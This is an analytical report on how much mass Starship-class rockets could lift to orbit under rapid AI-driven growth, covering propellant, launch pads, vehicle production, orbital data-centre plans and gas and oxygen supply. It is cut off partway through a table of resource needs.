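# Physical Limits on How Much Mass Rockets Can Lift from Earth under Rapid AI-Driven Growth

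## How rockets lift mass and what could limit the total

Everything that people have put into orbit has gone up on a chemical rocket, which burns fuel with oxygen it carries and pushes itself forward by expelling the hot gas backward. In 2025 the world's rockets carried roughly 3,000 t of satellites and other cargo into space, about one load for a small coastal freighter. Rockets are expensive, largely because operators throw away all or part of the vehicle on each flight, and that expense has kept the total small.

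That could change. SpaceX, the American company that launches most of the world's satellites, is testing Starship, a rocket whose two stages are both meant to return to the launch site and fly again. If artificial intelligence takes over much of research, engineering and manufacturing, industry might grow far faster than it ever has, and factories might mass-produce rockets as they now do cars. Price would then matter much less. The limits on tonnage would instead be physical: the supply of propellant, the number of launch pads, the danger to people nearby, and the effect of exhaust on the upper atmosphere.

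### Orbital speed and the rocket equation

Reaching space is easy compared with staying there. A rocket that climbs straight up to 275 km, the height of Starship's latest flight, falls straight back down. To stay up, a spacecraft has to move sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. For a circular orbit that speed is

v = √(GM / r)

where GM is the gravitational constant times the Earth's mass (3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²) and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. At 275 km, r is about 6,650 km and v comes to 7.7 km/s, or once around the planet every 90 minutes. Low Earth orbit (LEO) takes in everything up to about 2,000 km, where the speed is still 6.9 km/s.

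The rocket has to supply more than this because gravity and air drag slow it by a total of 1.5 to 2 km/s on the way up. The Earth's eastward spin contributes a few tenths of a km/s, so the rocket usually has to supply about 9.4 km/s.

Energy is not the reason rockets are so big. A kilogram moving at 7.7 km/s has about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, and burning a kilogram of methane releases 50. The trouble is that a rocket has nothing to push against except its own propellant, and early in the flight it must also accelerate all the propellant that it will burn later. Each bit of gas that leaves at speed vₑ adds a little speed to whatever mass remains. Adding up those gains over the whole burn gives the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

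Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, m₀ the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. Because of the logarithm, the mass ratio m₀/m₁ has to grow exponentially with the speed gained. Exhaust from a methane engine leaves at about 3.2 km/s at sea level and 3.7 km/s in a vacuum. At an average of 3.5 km/s, a single-stage rocket needs a mass ratio of e^(9.4/3.5), or nearly 15, to gain 9.4 km/s. Propellant would make up 93% of its mass at lift-off, and the tanks, engines, heat shield and cargo would have to fit within the other 7%.

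Engineers get around this by stacking two rockets and dropping the lower one, the booster, once it is nearly empty. Suppose, in round numbers, that a rocket like Starship has a booster that weighs 275 t empty and holds 3,400 t of propellant, and an upper stage (the ship) that weighs 100 t empty, holds 1,500 t of propellant and carries 150 t of cargo. Suppose too that the booster keeps 300 t of its propellant for the trip home and the ship keeps 30 t.

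- The booster's burn takes the whole stack from 5,425 t to 2,325 t. At an average exhaust speed of 3.3 km/s, that is worth 2.8 km/s.
- The ship's burn takes it from 1,750 t to 280 t. At 3.6 km/s, that is worth 6.6 km/s.

The total is 9.4 km/s, just enough to reach orbit. So 4,900 t of propellant puts 150 t of cargo into orbit, or about 33 kg of propellant per kilogram of cargo. Reuse accounts for a good part of that, since nearly half of the 280 t that reaches orbit is the ship and its landing propellant. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, list a payload of 250 t for a partly reusable Starship and 150 t for a fully reusable one. The partly reusable version would burn about 20 kg of propellant per kilogram of cargo, so full reuse saves hardware but uses more propellant.

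### The reference rocket and the four launch rates

In *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, Ohs, Stock and colleagues (2025) estimated the carbon footprint of launching computers. Their figures for Starship are 3,870 t of liquid oxygen and 1,030 t of liquid methane (together called methalox), and a payload of 150 t, which they describe as the best case. The reference rocket for all the limits compared below is fully reusable and has these figures.

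No Starship that has flown matches the reference rocket. The current version, V3, carries up to 100 t to low Earth orbit, according to The Space Review. Its larger tanks hold about 5,250 t of propellant, so it burns about 52 kg per kilogram of cargo. The planned fourth version should lift about 200 t on roughly 6,350 t of propellant, or about 32 kg per kilogram. For a given number of launches, V3 would lift a third less than the reference rocket, and the fourth version a third more. Propellant use per tonne of cargo, which matters for pollution, would be 60% higher than the reference rocket's with V3 and about the same with the fourth version.

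Four launch rates, each ten times the one before, cover the range from SpaceX's stated ambitions to something much larger.

| Launches a year | Mass to orbit (million tonnes) | One launch every | Multiple of the 2025 world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9 hours | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 53 minutes | about 500 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 5 minutes | about 5,000 |
| 1 million | 150 | 32 seconds | about 50,000 |

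*SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, envisions thousands of Starship launches a year from at least three sites. That falls between the first two rows. The last two rows make sense only if fast growth creates huge demand for mass in orbit, such as for data centres.

Launch sites turn into tonnage by a simple product:

mass per year = pads × launches per pad per day × 365 × payload

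Ten pads that each launch every eight hours give 10 × 3 × 365 = 10,950 launches a year. At 150 t per launch, that is 1.64 million tonnes, slightly above the second row of the table. A million launches a year at the same pace would take about 913 pads. The formula assumes no days are lost to storms, inspections or repairs, so real sites would need more pads.

### Launches and Starship in late 2026

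The latest full year, 2025, set records for orbital launches. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a catalogue by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 329 attempts to reach orbit, of which 321 succeeded. Other tallies are slightly lower, partly because they define orbital attempts differently. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) cites a count of 324, which excludes five Starship tests that were designed to stop short of orbit.

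Mass is harder to determine because many satellite owners do not publish it. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* estimates 2,712 t of spacecraft, while Jonathan's Space Pages give 3,194 t. This 18% difference hardly matters here because the lowest reference rate is about 50 times either number. About 20 flights of the reference rocket would have lifted the year's cargo.

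SpaceX made 170 of the 329 attempts, 165 of them with its partly reusable Falcon 9, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. Its share of the mass is larger, at about 82% according to BryceTech's figures. This agrees with SpaceX's statement in its stock-market prospectus, reported by Fortune (2026), that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023.

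SpaceX's other five attempts in 2025 were Starship tests, which put no cargo into orbit. Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight test, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. SpaceX cut that mission short after one of the ship's engines shut down early, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). Flight 15 lifted off from Texas on 13 November, released another 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. It came down 22.5 hours after liftoff between the mechanical arms of its launch tower, the first time a launch tower had caught a spacecraft returning from orbit.

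On that flight, the booster diverted itself away from the tower and splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico. Smith reports that the guidance system found it out of position, while Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, reports a fuel-system alarm. SpaceX was still investigating when both accounts appeared.

Starship's record of reuse is still limited. Towers have caught three boosters, on Flights 5, 7 and 8, and SpaceX has flown two of them a second time. No ship has flown twice, and no single flight has brought back both stages. Of the 15 tests, ten succeeded and five failed. SpaceX also has not shown that it can pump cold propellant from one ship to another in orbit, which flights to the Moon require but flights to low orbit do not. As of 5 December 2026, Flight 15 was the latest. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait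 marquer un tournant*, expects Flight 16 during December with two new vehicles, so neither stage would be a reflight, and thinks the first launch from Florida may wait until February.

SpaceX is nonetheless planning many more launches. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*, reports that the company has permission for 25 Starship launches a year from Texas and has asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that licenses launches, for 456. With the reference payload, the 25 permitted launches could lift 3,750 t, more than the whole world lifted in 2025. The 456 would lift about 68,000 t, a little under half of the lowest reference rate.

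### Why cost is left out

Cost limits spaceflight today, and would continue to do so for some time in an economy of the present size. Jones and colleagues list a cost of $10 million to $100 million per Starship launch, based on statements Musk made in 2022. They give $67 to $900 per kilogram, compared with at least $1,400 for Falcon Heavy, the largest rocket SpaceX has in regular service. The per-kilogram figures assume a full rocket, and the low end of the Starship range depends on far more reuse than Starship has achieved. Even at these prices, 10,000 launches a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. A million launches a year would cost $10 trillion to $100 trillion, while the world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year.

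But a price mostly reflects the labour, machinery and energy that go into a thing, and rapid AI-driven growth would multiply all three. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a million launches at the lower price would take about a thousandth of its output. The stratosphere would not grow with the economy, so it is useful to ask what would stop the growth of launches if money did not, however likely or unlikely such economic growth is.

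### Capacity limits and damage limits

A capacity limit is one that more construction removes. For example, each flight of the reference rocket needs 3,870 t of oxygen, and if existing plants cannot supply that much, companies can build more. This may take years and a great deal of electricity, and for a while the shortage may be the only limit that anyone notices.

Soot works differently. A rocket engine leaves some tiny carbon particles in the upper air, where they absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings. Doubling the number of launch pads does nothing about this except to make room for twice as much soot. That makes it a damage limit: the harm grows with the number of launches, and construction does not reduce it. If the harm is proportional to the number of launches, the limit is

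launches per year = harm people will accept per year ÷ harm per launch

Scientists can work out the harm per launch from physics and chemistry, but how much harm to accept is a political choice, so a damage limit is never as definite as running out of propellant. The limit can also change if a cleaner engine or a different fuel lowers the harm per launch, sometimes by a lot.

Whether rockets add much carbon dioxide to the atmosphere depends on the launch rate. Ohs and colleagues calculate that burning 1,030 t of methane per launch produces about 2,830 t of the gas. At 10,000 launches a year, that is 28 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the world's current emissions from fossil fuels. At a million launches, it is 2.8 billion tonnes, or about 7%. Operators could avoid most of this by making methane from carbon dioxide captured from the air, but their rockets would still emit soot, because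 synthetic methane burns the same way as natural methane.

Building more can only partly relieve some limits. A launch pad needs a hazard area around it, meaning ground, sea or airspace that people must leave in case of an explosion or falling debris. Builders can add more pads, but each one needs more empty coast, and accidents still increase with the number of flights.

### The air a rocket crosses

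The harm exhaust does depends heavily on the altitude at which the rocket releases it. The lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, extends up to 10 to 15 km and contains all the weather and most of the air. Rain washes soot out of it within days or weeks. A Starship-class rocket passes through it in a little over a minute.

The stratosphere lies above it, extends to about 50 km and contains the ozone layer. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet sunlight and heats the air, so the stratosphere gets warmer with height. Warm air on top of cold air is stable and mixes slowly, and there is no rain to wash particles out. Fine particles can therefore stay for years and spread around the globe, which is why a tonne of soot from a rocket does more harm than a tonne from a truck. The booster crosses this layer in about another minute with its engines still burning.

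The mesosphere comes next, from 50 km to about 85 km. It is too high for balloons and too low for satellites, and scientists have measured it less well than the layers above and below it. The ship separates from the booster at roughly 65 to 70 km and burns most of its propellant above that height, on its way into the thermosphere, the very thin air where low satellites orbit. On the way back, it re-enters the mesosphere at more than 7 km/s and has to lose nearly all of that speed through air drag. The shock wave in front of it gets hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. A reusable ship produces these gases on every flight, however cleanly its engines burn.

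## One million data-centre satellites: how many launches fast AI growth could require

Launching 10,000 or more rockets a year would require cargo to fill them, and the largest cargo anyone has formally proposed is computers. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that assigns radio frequencies, for permission to operate up to one million satellites carrying AI chips. It now has about 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the new satellites would fly at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. Some orbits would be tilted 30 degrees to the equator, and the rest would be sun-synchronous, passing near the poles and turning slowly through the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. A sun-synchronous satellite that follows the line between day and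 night is almost always in sunlight.

This sunlight is the main attraction of orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Data centres in orbit also don't need a grid connection, which can take up to five years to get in many parts of the US.

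Competitors, astronomers and environmental advocates objected. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that Starship could lift "millions of tons" a year, and gave a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, split about evenly between the two kinds of orbit.

The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked for no deployment deadlines, but the FCC set distant ones. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC ruled that environmental effects lie outside its jurisdiction.

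The licence commits SpaceX to very little, since it allows seven years to launch the first satellite. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of the chips. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the plan, but launches are indeed limited, because US authorities have so far cleared only about 145 Starship flights a year. SpaceX is more hopeful and, according to Fortune's report on its prospectus, plans to launch the first computing satellites as early as 2028.

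### From gigawatts to launches

The AI industry measures data centres by the power they draw. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand of those. Turning power into launches takes two more numbers, the power that each tonne of satellite supports and the tonnes that each rocket carries:

launches = power ÷ (power per tonne × tonnes per launch)

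At SpaceX's figure of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts (GW) of computing annually, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal*. The reference rocket carries 150 tonnes, so each launch would deliver 15 megawatts (MW), and 100 GW would take about 6,700 launches.

A figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne looks optimistic for the first satellites. Musk and the SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl described a draft design, AI-1, in a June conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). It would draw 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average, about as much as one rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Its panels would produce 250 watts per square metre, so it would need 600 square metres. The panels on SpaceX's next Starlink satellite weigh 554 kg for 257 square metres, according to Forethought. At the same weight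 per square metre, AI-1's panels alone would weigh 1.3 t, but at 100 kilowatts per tonne the entire satellite, including its chips and radiators, should weigh only 1.2 to 1.5 t. Forethought thinks a stripped-down panel could weigh a little over half as much, which would leave some mass for the rest of the satellite, but nobody has flown one at this scale.

Forethought's scenarios imply far heavier satellites. In its slow case, 1,095 launches put about 4 GW into orbit, which is 3.7 MW per launch, or 24 kW per tonne. This is a quarter of the earlier figure, so the same total power would take four times as many launches.

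| Computing launched | Mass at 100 kW per tonne | Launches | Mass at 24 kW per tonne | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 10,000 t | 67 | 41,000 t | 270 |
| 100 GW | 1 million t | 6,700 | 4.1 million t | 27,000 |
| 1 TW | 10 million t | 67,000 | 41 million t | 270,000 |

A million satellites like AI-1 would draw 120 GW on average. Launching all of them would take 8,000 flights of the reference rocket with the light satellites, or 33,000 with the heavy ones. The busiest period under the FCC's deadlines would be the last two years, when SpaceX would have to launch half the fleet, which would take 2,000 to 8,200 flights a year.

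Forethought assumes that each satellite lasts five years, then burns up in the atmosphere and needs replacing. Keeping a million satellites in orbit therefore means launching 200,000 replacements a year indefinitely, on 1,600 to 6,600 annual flights. Even the largest constellation that any regulator has approved would need fewer than 10,000 launches a year.

### A terawatt a year, and then the Moon

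Musk wants more than a million satellites. In a talk to the staff of xAI, the AI company that SpaceX has bought, he spoke of launching 100 to 200 GW of data centres every year and perhaps eventually a terawatt a year. To go beyond a terawatt, he said, "you have to go to the moon." Factories there would make the satellites, and a mass driver, a long electromagnetic track, would launch them into space without rockets. Gizmodo's *‘We’ll Find the Remnants of Ancient Alien Civilizations’* has the full text of the talk.

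Musk later told investors that Starship would lift over a million tonnes a year and "probably ultimately 10 million", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, 10 million tonnes corresponds to one terawatt, so the two statements agree. Musk did not explain in either the xAI talk or the June conversation why launches from Earth should stop growing at that point.

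In *How to build a lunar mass driver* (2026), the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer estimates that a Starship can carry 15 MW, so a terawatt a year would take 67,000 launches, or one every eight minutes. Handmer later writes of "hundreds of thousands" of launches and more than 10 million tonnes of cargo. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because 67,000 launches of 150 t each would already carry 10 million tonnes. The larger number of launches would fit satellites as heavy as Forethought's.

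Handmer doubts that a mass driver on the Moon would pay for itself by making launches cheaper. Even at $500 per kilogram, launching would account for only 5% of the cost of putting an AI satellite in orbit, because the chips cost so much. Building factories on the Moon would make sense only if something capped the number of launches from Earth and drove the price up, perhaps to the Space Shuttle's $50,000 per kilogram. Handmer mentions in passing speculation about damage to the upper atmosphere, but does not work out whether it would cap launches.

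Launching a terawatt of computing a year would take a launch rate between the second and third reference rates if the satellites are light, and between the third and fourth if they are heavy. A million launches a year would carry 4 to 15 TW of new computing annually. Humanity now uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 TW.

### Forethought's slow and fast cases

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published the most detailed estimate of how quickly launches could grow. Its two scenarios are based on how many factories there are, how many Starships each one makes, and how quickly each Starship can fly again.

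In the slow case, Starship suffers many setbacks and becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. By 2031, three factories have built 18 Starships, and each flies once every six days. That gives 18 × 365 ÷ 6 = 1,095 launches that year. They carry 4 GW of data centres, compared with the about 100 GW that forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by 2030.

In the fast case, Starship is flying repeatedly by 2027. SpaceX adds two factories by the end of that year, for a total of four, and has at least 48 Starships by early 2028. With a one-day turnaround, the growing fleet makes more than 10,000 launches in 2028, and by the end of 2030 up to 100 GW of computing is in orbit. These numbers are consistent, since at 3.7 MW per launch, 100 GW takes about 27,000 launches, or a little under three years at 10,000 a year.

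The dates are much harder to believe. Forethought's fast case reaches 10,000 launches in 2028, sixty times SpaceX's 2025 total and with a much larger rocket. Those launches would lift 1.5 million tonnes. In June, Musk hoped to reach a million tonnes a year in about three years, around the middle of 2029. That is less mass at a later date, and his schedules usually slip.

One commenter on Forethought's newsletter also called the work far too optimistic, pointing out that even the slow case has three Starships launching every day in 2031. The commenter gave less than a 5% chance that by 2032 Starship would fly daily or that launch prices would fall to $100 per kilogram. Other readers complained that the fast case leaves no time for failed development steps, slow factory openings or bad weather. Events since May do not clearly favour either side. Starship began releasing Starlink satellites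 in 2026, as the fast case requires, but by early December no ship had flown twice.

Forethought's estimate excludes transformative AI, defined as AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both cases therefore describe SpaceX growing as a very successful company might today, with human engineers and ordinary factories. If AI designed the rockets and robots built them, SpaceX might reach the fast case later than estimated and then keep growing.

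### Building the fleet and replacing it

The number of rockets that a launch rate requires depends on how often each one flies:

vehicles in service = launches per year ÷ flights per vehicle per year

Rockets also wear out, and the number of new ones needed each year to keep up depends on how long they last:

new vehicles per year = launches per year ÷ flights in a vehicle's lifetime

A faster turnaround shrinks the fleet but doesn't reduce the number of replacements, because each vehicle reaches the end of its life sooner. Forethought's scenarios don't seem to account for this. In the slow case, 18 Starships fly 61 times each in 2031, and in the fast case, 48 fly about 200 times each in 2028. Yet Forethought's price estimates assume that a Starship lasts only 10 flights at about $100 per kilogram, or 25 at about $50. If vehicles last 25 flights, the slow case uses up 44 Starships a year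 and the fast case 400.

The same problem affects Handmer's suggestion that about 10 boosters and a few hundred ships could handle 67,000 launches a year. The fleet needs fewer boosters than ships because a booster comes back within minutes, whereas a ship often has to stay up until the Earth's rotation brings the launch site back under its orbit (Flight 15 lasted 22.5 hours). But each of the 10 boosters would have to fly 18 times a day, or 6,700 times a year. The record for a Falcon 9 booster is 33 reuses, according to Forethought. If a Starship booster lasted 100 flights, SpaceX would have to build 670 of them a year to keep 10 in service.

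The table shows what the reference launch rates require. For simplicity, it treats a booster and a ship as a single vehicle.

| Launches a year | Fleet, one flight every six days | Fleet, one flight a day | New vehicles a year if each lasts 25 flights | New vehicles a year if each lasts 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 3 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 164 | 27 | 400 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,640 | 274 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
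| 1 million | 16,400 | 2,740 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

SpaceX is far from these numbers. Its five Starship tests in 2025 used five new ships and three new boosters, so it built at least that many that year, and probably not many more. Engines may be harder to supply than hulls. Each Starship has 39 Raptors, 33 on the booster and six on the ship, so 400 new vehicles a year would need 15,600 engines, or 43 a day, if none were reused on another rocket. In 2022 SpaceX was making roughly one a day.

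Aircraft factories show that a large, complicated machine can be built at a rate of 400 a year. Forethought notes that Boeing builds about 38 to 42 of its 737 airliners a month, which is nearly 500 a year. An airliner probably has more parts than a Starship. SpaceX has talked of eventually making about 365 Starships a year. Those would support about 9,000 launches a year if each flew 25 times, or 36,500 if each flew 100 times.

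A million launches a year would require manufacturing on the scale of the car industry, at least by weight. The world's car and truck factories produce something like 140 million tonnes of vehicles a year, and the launches would carry 150 million tonnes of satellites. Replacing worn-out rockets would take 40,000 new pairs of boosters and ships a year. Each pair weighs about 375 t empty, so together they would add 15 million tonnes. Once a Starship lasts more than two or three flights, the satellites it carries over its lifetime weigh more than the vehicle and so require more factory output.

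A shortage of chips could limit orbital data centres before a shortage of rockets does. Musk said in June that the world's chipmakers seemed to be on course to produce enough chips for about 100 GW of AI computing a year. He said a terawatt would require a factory of 100 million square feet (about 9 square kilometres), ten times the size of Tesla's in Texas. Forethought also expects chip production to limit orbital data centres more than launches will.

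These are all capacity limits, which companies can sometimes remove quickly. Tesla opened five very large plants between 2016 and 2022, about one every 14 months, and built the one in Shanghai in 168 working days.

### Six or seven doublings

Going from 10,000 launches a year to a million means growing a hundredfold. The number of doublings is

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64

How long that takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

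| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Time from 10,000 to 1 million launches |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, like the world economy now | 23 years | 156 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| Falcon 9 flights, 2020 to 2025 | 22 months | 12 years |
| Doubling every year | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 2 years |

Economists who write about AI often use 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth. The Falcon 9 row shows that one company can grow faster than that for a while without advanced AI. Forethought lists a rise from about 25 rockets in 2020 to 165 in 2025 as production, but 165 is the number of Falcon 9 flights, most of them on used boosters. The figure is still useful here because the number of flights is what has to grow. The last row is Musk's aspiration for orbital computing, which he asked listeners to take with a grain of salt: 1 GW a year by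 the end of 2027, 10 GW a year one year later and 100 GW a year the year after that.

Doubling every year is a reasonable guess for an economy in which robots build factories that make more robots, but no such economy exists to measure. The Shanghai plant suggests that a single factory could copy itself in under a year. But the plant went up that quickly only because steelworks, parts makers and power stations already existed to supply it. A doubling economy must double those too, along with the mines that supply them and the chip factories, which now take several years to build.

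Launches could at first grow faster than the rest of the economy by taking a larger share of it. At 10,000 launches a year, with vehicles that last 25 flights, the new rockets built each year would weigh 150,000 t, less than a ten-thousandth of the world's annual steel production. By a million launches a year, the satellites alone would weigh as much as all the world's new cars and trucks, leaving little room for launches to take a larger share. After that, the launch rate could grow only about as fast as industry does.

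Some steps are also hard to speed up. AI might design a better heat shield in an afternoon, but showing that one survives 100 flights requires flying it 100 times, which takes more than three months at one flight a day. Flying several ships at once does not make any one of them accumulate flights faster.

Rapid growth would also leave less time to notice damage. SpaceX told the FCC that it would deploy its satellites in phases, monitor their effects on the atmosphere and adjust as it went. That works if the measurements come back before the next phase begins. Because soot lingers in the stratosphere, its full effect appears well after the launches that put it there. If launches double every year and scientists need three years to collect and analyse their data, the annual number of launches will have grown eightfold by the time the results are ready.

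## Fuel and oxygen for Starship: from a Texas pipeline to world supply

Starship's propellant has so far arrived mostly by road. Each launch takes more than 200 tanker trucks of liquid methane, oxygen and nitrogen (Clark 2025, *Fuel supply is a bottleneck for Starship*). Only one two-lane highway leads to Starbase, SpaceX's launch site and company town in Texas. At 1,000 launches a year, a truck would have to arrive every two and a half minutes, day and night. SpaceX plans to replace the trucks with a gas pipeline and with plants that make the liquids next to the launch pads.

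The pipeline, Starpipe, would run eight miles (13 km) from the Port of Brownsville to Starbase. Reuters' *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets* (2026) reports that SpaceX planned to start construction in July 2026 and to have the line in service by 26 January 2027. SpaceX has also signed more than 100 oil and gas leases with Texas landowners since 2023, according to BIC Magazine, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, has said it is looking into drilling for its own gas.

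Starpipe is 16 inches (41 cm) wide, far more than SpaceX needs for the 25 launches a year it may now make from Texas. A rough calculation shows how much more. At 100 bar, the low end of what SpaceX plans for a similar line in Florida, methane has a density of about 80 kg per cubic metre. If it moves through the pipe at a gentle 5 metres per second, then

flow = density × cross-section × speed = 80 × 0.118 × 5 ≈ 47 kg/s

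That is about 4,000 t a day, enough for nearly four launches. One such pipe could fuel about 1,400 launches a year, more than the lowest reference rate. At 25 launches a year, it could deliver the year's methane in under a week.

### Plants at the launch sites

Oxygen makes up almost four-fifths of the propellant, so an oxygen plant would take more trucks off the road than Starpipe. In July 2025, Cameron County commissioners voted three to one to approve one at Starbase, despite complaints that it would be less than 300 feet from the dunes, according to The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX wins OK to build plant that creates liquid oxygen for rockets* (2025). Linde, an industrial gas company, was already building a $100 million plant in nearby Brownsville to supply Starbase with oxygen and nitrogen (Construction Equipment Guide, *Linde Starts On Air Separation Plant to Supply SpaceX Facility*, 2025).

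SpaceX's oxygen plant can't end truck deliveries by itself, because it makes no methane. The local television station KRGV reported that deliveries would end once the plant was running, but SpaceX also needs a liquefier to turn pipeline gas into liquid. Clark describes plans for two at Starbase.

In Florida, a SpaceX subsidiary called Coastal Connect Services wants to lay a second 16-inch line, running 32.4 miles (52 km) from an interstate pipeline to Cape Canaveral. The company's *Responses to June 26, 2026, Staff Data Requests* (2026) give August 2027 as the target date and say that SpaceX now needs "hundreds of truckloads of LNG per launch". LNG is liquefied natural gas, which is mostly methane. Starship uses about 630,000 gallons of methane, and an American LNG trailer holds about 10,000 gallons, so about 60 loads should be enough. The figure of "hundreds" makes sense if it also includes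 oxygen and nitrogen.

SpaceX has reserved all of the Florida line's capacity. Blue Origin's New Glenn and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan burn the same fuel at the Cape, but Boyer (2026) notes in *SpaceX Subsidiary Seeks State Approval for 32-mile Gas Pipeline Through Brevard* that the filings mention neither company. SpaceX argues in its petition that a separate line keeps its demand off existing pipelines in a part of the state where capacity is short. That is true of the local pipelines, but the gas would still come from the interstate system that feeds much of Florida, and at high launch rates somebody would have to enlarge that system too.

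Both of SpaceX's Starship sites in Florida are due to get their own liquefiers and air separation units, and the company plans similar plants in Louisiana. FAA's *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle* covers up to 44 launches a year from Launch Complex 39A at Kennedy Space Center, and allows SpaceX to truck in methane and oxygen until its plant is ready. At Space Launch Complex 37, a few kilometres away, SpaceX has environmental approval for 76 launches a year from two pads. The tanks there will hold about 16,500 tons of oxygen and 5,000 tons of methane. That is enough for about 2.5 launches according to NASASpaceflight (2025), but about four launches of the reference rocket. NASASpaceflight may be assuming a larger Starship and including propellant that boils away during loading.

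Even with four launches' worth in storage, the tanks would be empty in 16 hours if each pad launched every eight hours, so the plants would have to run almost without a break. For 76 launches a year, the site needs about 800 t of oxygen a day, which is an ordinary output for an industrial plant. For six launches a day, it would need 23,000 t a day, about as much as the world's largest oxygen complexes make for refineries and chemical works.

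### How the plants make cold liquids

Pipeline gas contains some ethane, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water vapour along with the methane. A liquefier first removes the carbon dioxide and water, which would freeze and block the pipes. For rocket fuel it also removes most of the heavier hydrocarbons. It then cools the gas the way a kitchen refrigerator does. A compressor squeezes a refrigerant, a cooler carries off the heat, and the refrigerant turns very cold when it expands. At −162 °C the methane condenses and shrinks about 600-fold. Large plants use around 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per tonne, and small ones can use twice as much.

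An air separation unit distills liquefied air. This separates the nitrogen from the oxygen because nitrogen boils at −196 °C and oxygen at −183 °C.

1. Compressors squeeze filtered air to about six times atmospheric pressure, and beds of absorbent mineral remove the water and carbon dioxide.
2. A heat exchanger cools the air almost to the point of condensing, using the cold gases that are on their way out.
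3. The air enters a tall column full of trays or metal packing. Liquid trickles down while vapour rises past it, and at each level a little more nitrogen evaporates and a little more oxygen condenses.
4. Nearly pure nitrogen leaves at the top, and liquid oxygen collects at the bottom.

Most plants stack two columns, with the lower one at higher pressure. Pressure raises the temperature at which nitrogen condenses, so heat from nitrogen condensing in the lower column can boil the oxygen in the upper one. This saves a great deal of refrigeration.

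Steelworks use oxygen as a gas, which a large plant can make for 200 to 250 kWh per tonne because the cold oxygen cools the incoming air as it leaves. Rockets need liquid oxygen, which must stay cold when it leaves the plant and so can't cool the incoming air in the same way. The extra refrigeration brings the total to about 500 kWh per tonne. Better engineering could lower this, but not by a large factor, because thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 230 kWh for separating and liquefying a tonne of oxygen.

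For one flight of the reference rocket, these figures give

3,870 t × 500 kWh + 1,030 t × 300 kWh ≈ 2.2 million kWh

or 2.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Oxygen takes six-sevenths of it. A pad that launched every eight hours would draw 280 megawatts (MW) around the clock for its propellant alone, about as much as a large data centre. SpaceX could generate that power on site from the same gas. With efficient turbines this would take about 320 t of gas per launch, adding nearly a third to the amount that the pipeline has to carry.

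### What the four launch rates would take

The Energy Institute, an industry body, puts the world's natural gas production in 2024 at about 4.1 trillion cubic metres, which weighs some 2.9 billion tonnes. The International Gas Union counted 411 million tonnes of LNG trade that year. Oxygen is harder to count because many steelworks and chemical plants make their own. Steelmakers probably use 150 to 200 million tonnes a year, and chemical plants and coal gasifiers may bring the total to around 400 million. That total could easily be a third higher or lower.

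| Launches a year | Methane (million t) | Oxygen (million t) | Electricity (TWh) | Share of world gas output | Compared with LNG trade | Compared with industrial oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 3.87 | 2.2 | 0.04% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10.3 | 38.7 | 22 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 103 | 387 | 224 | 3.6% | 25% | about 100% |
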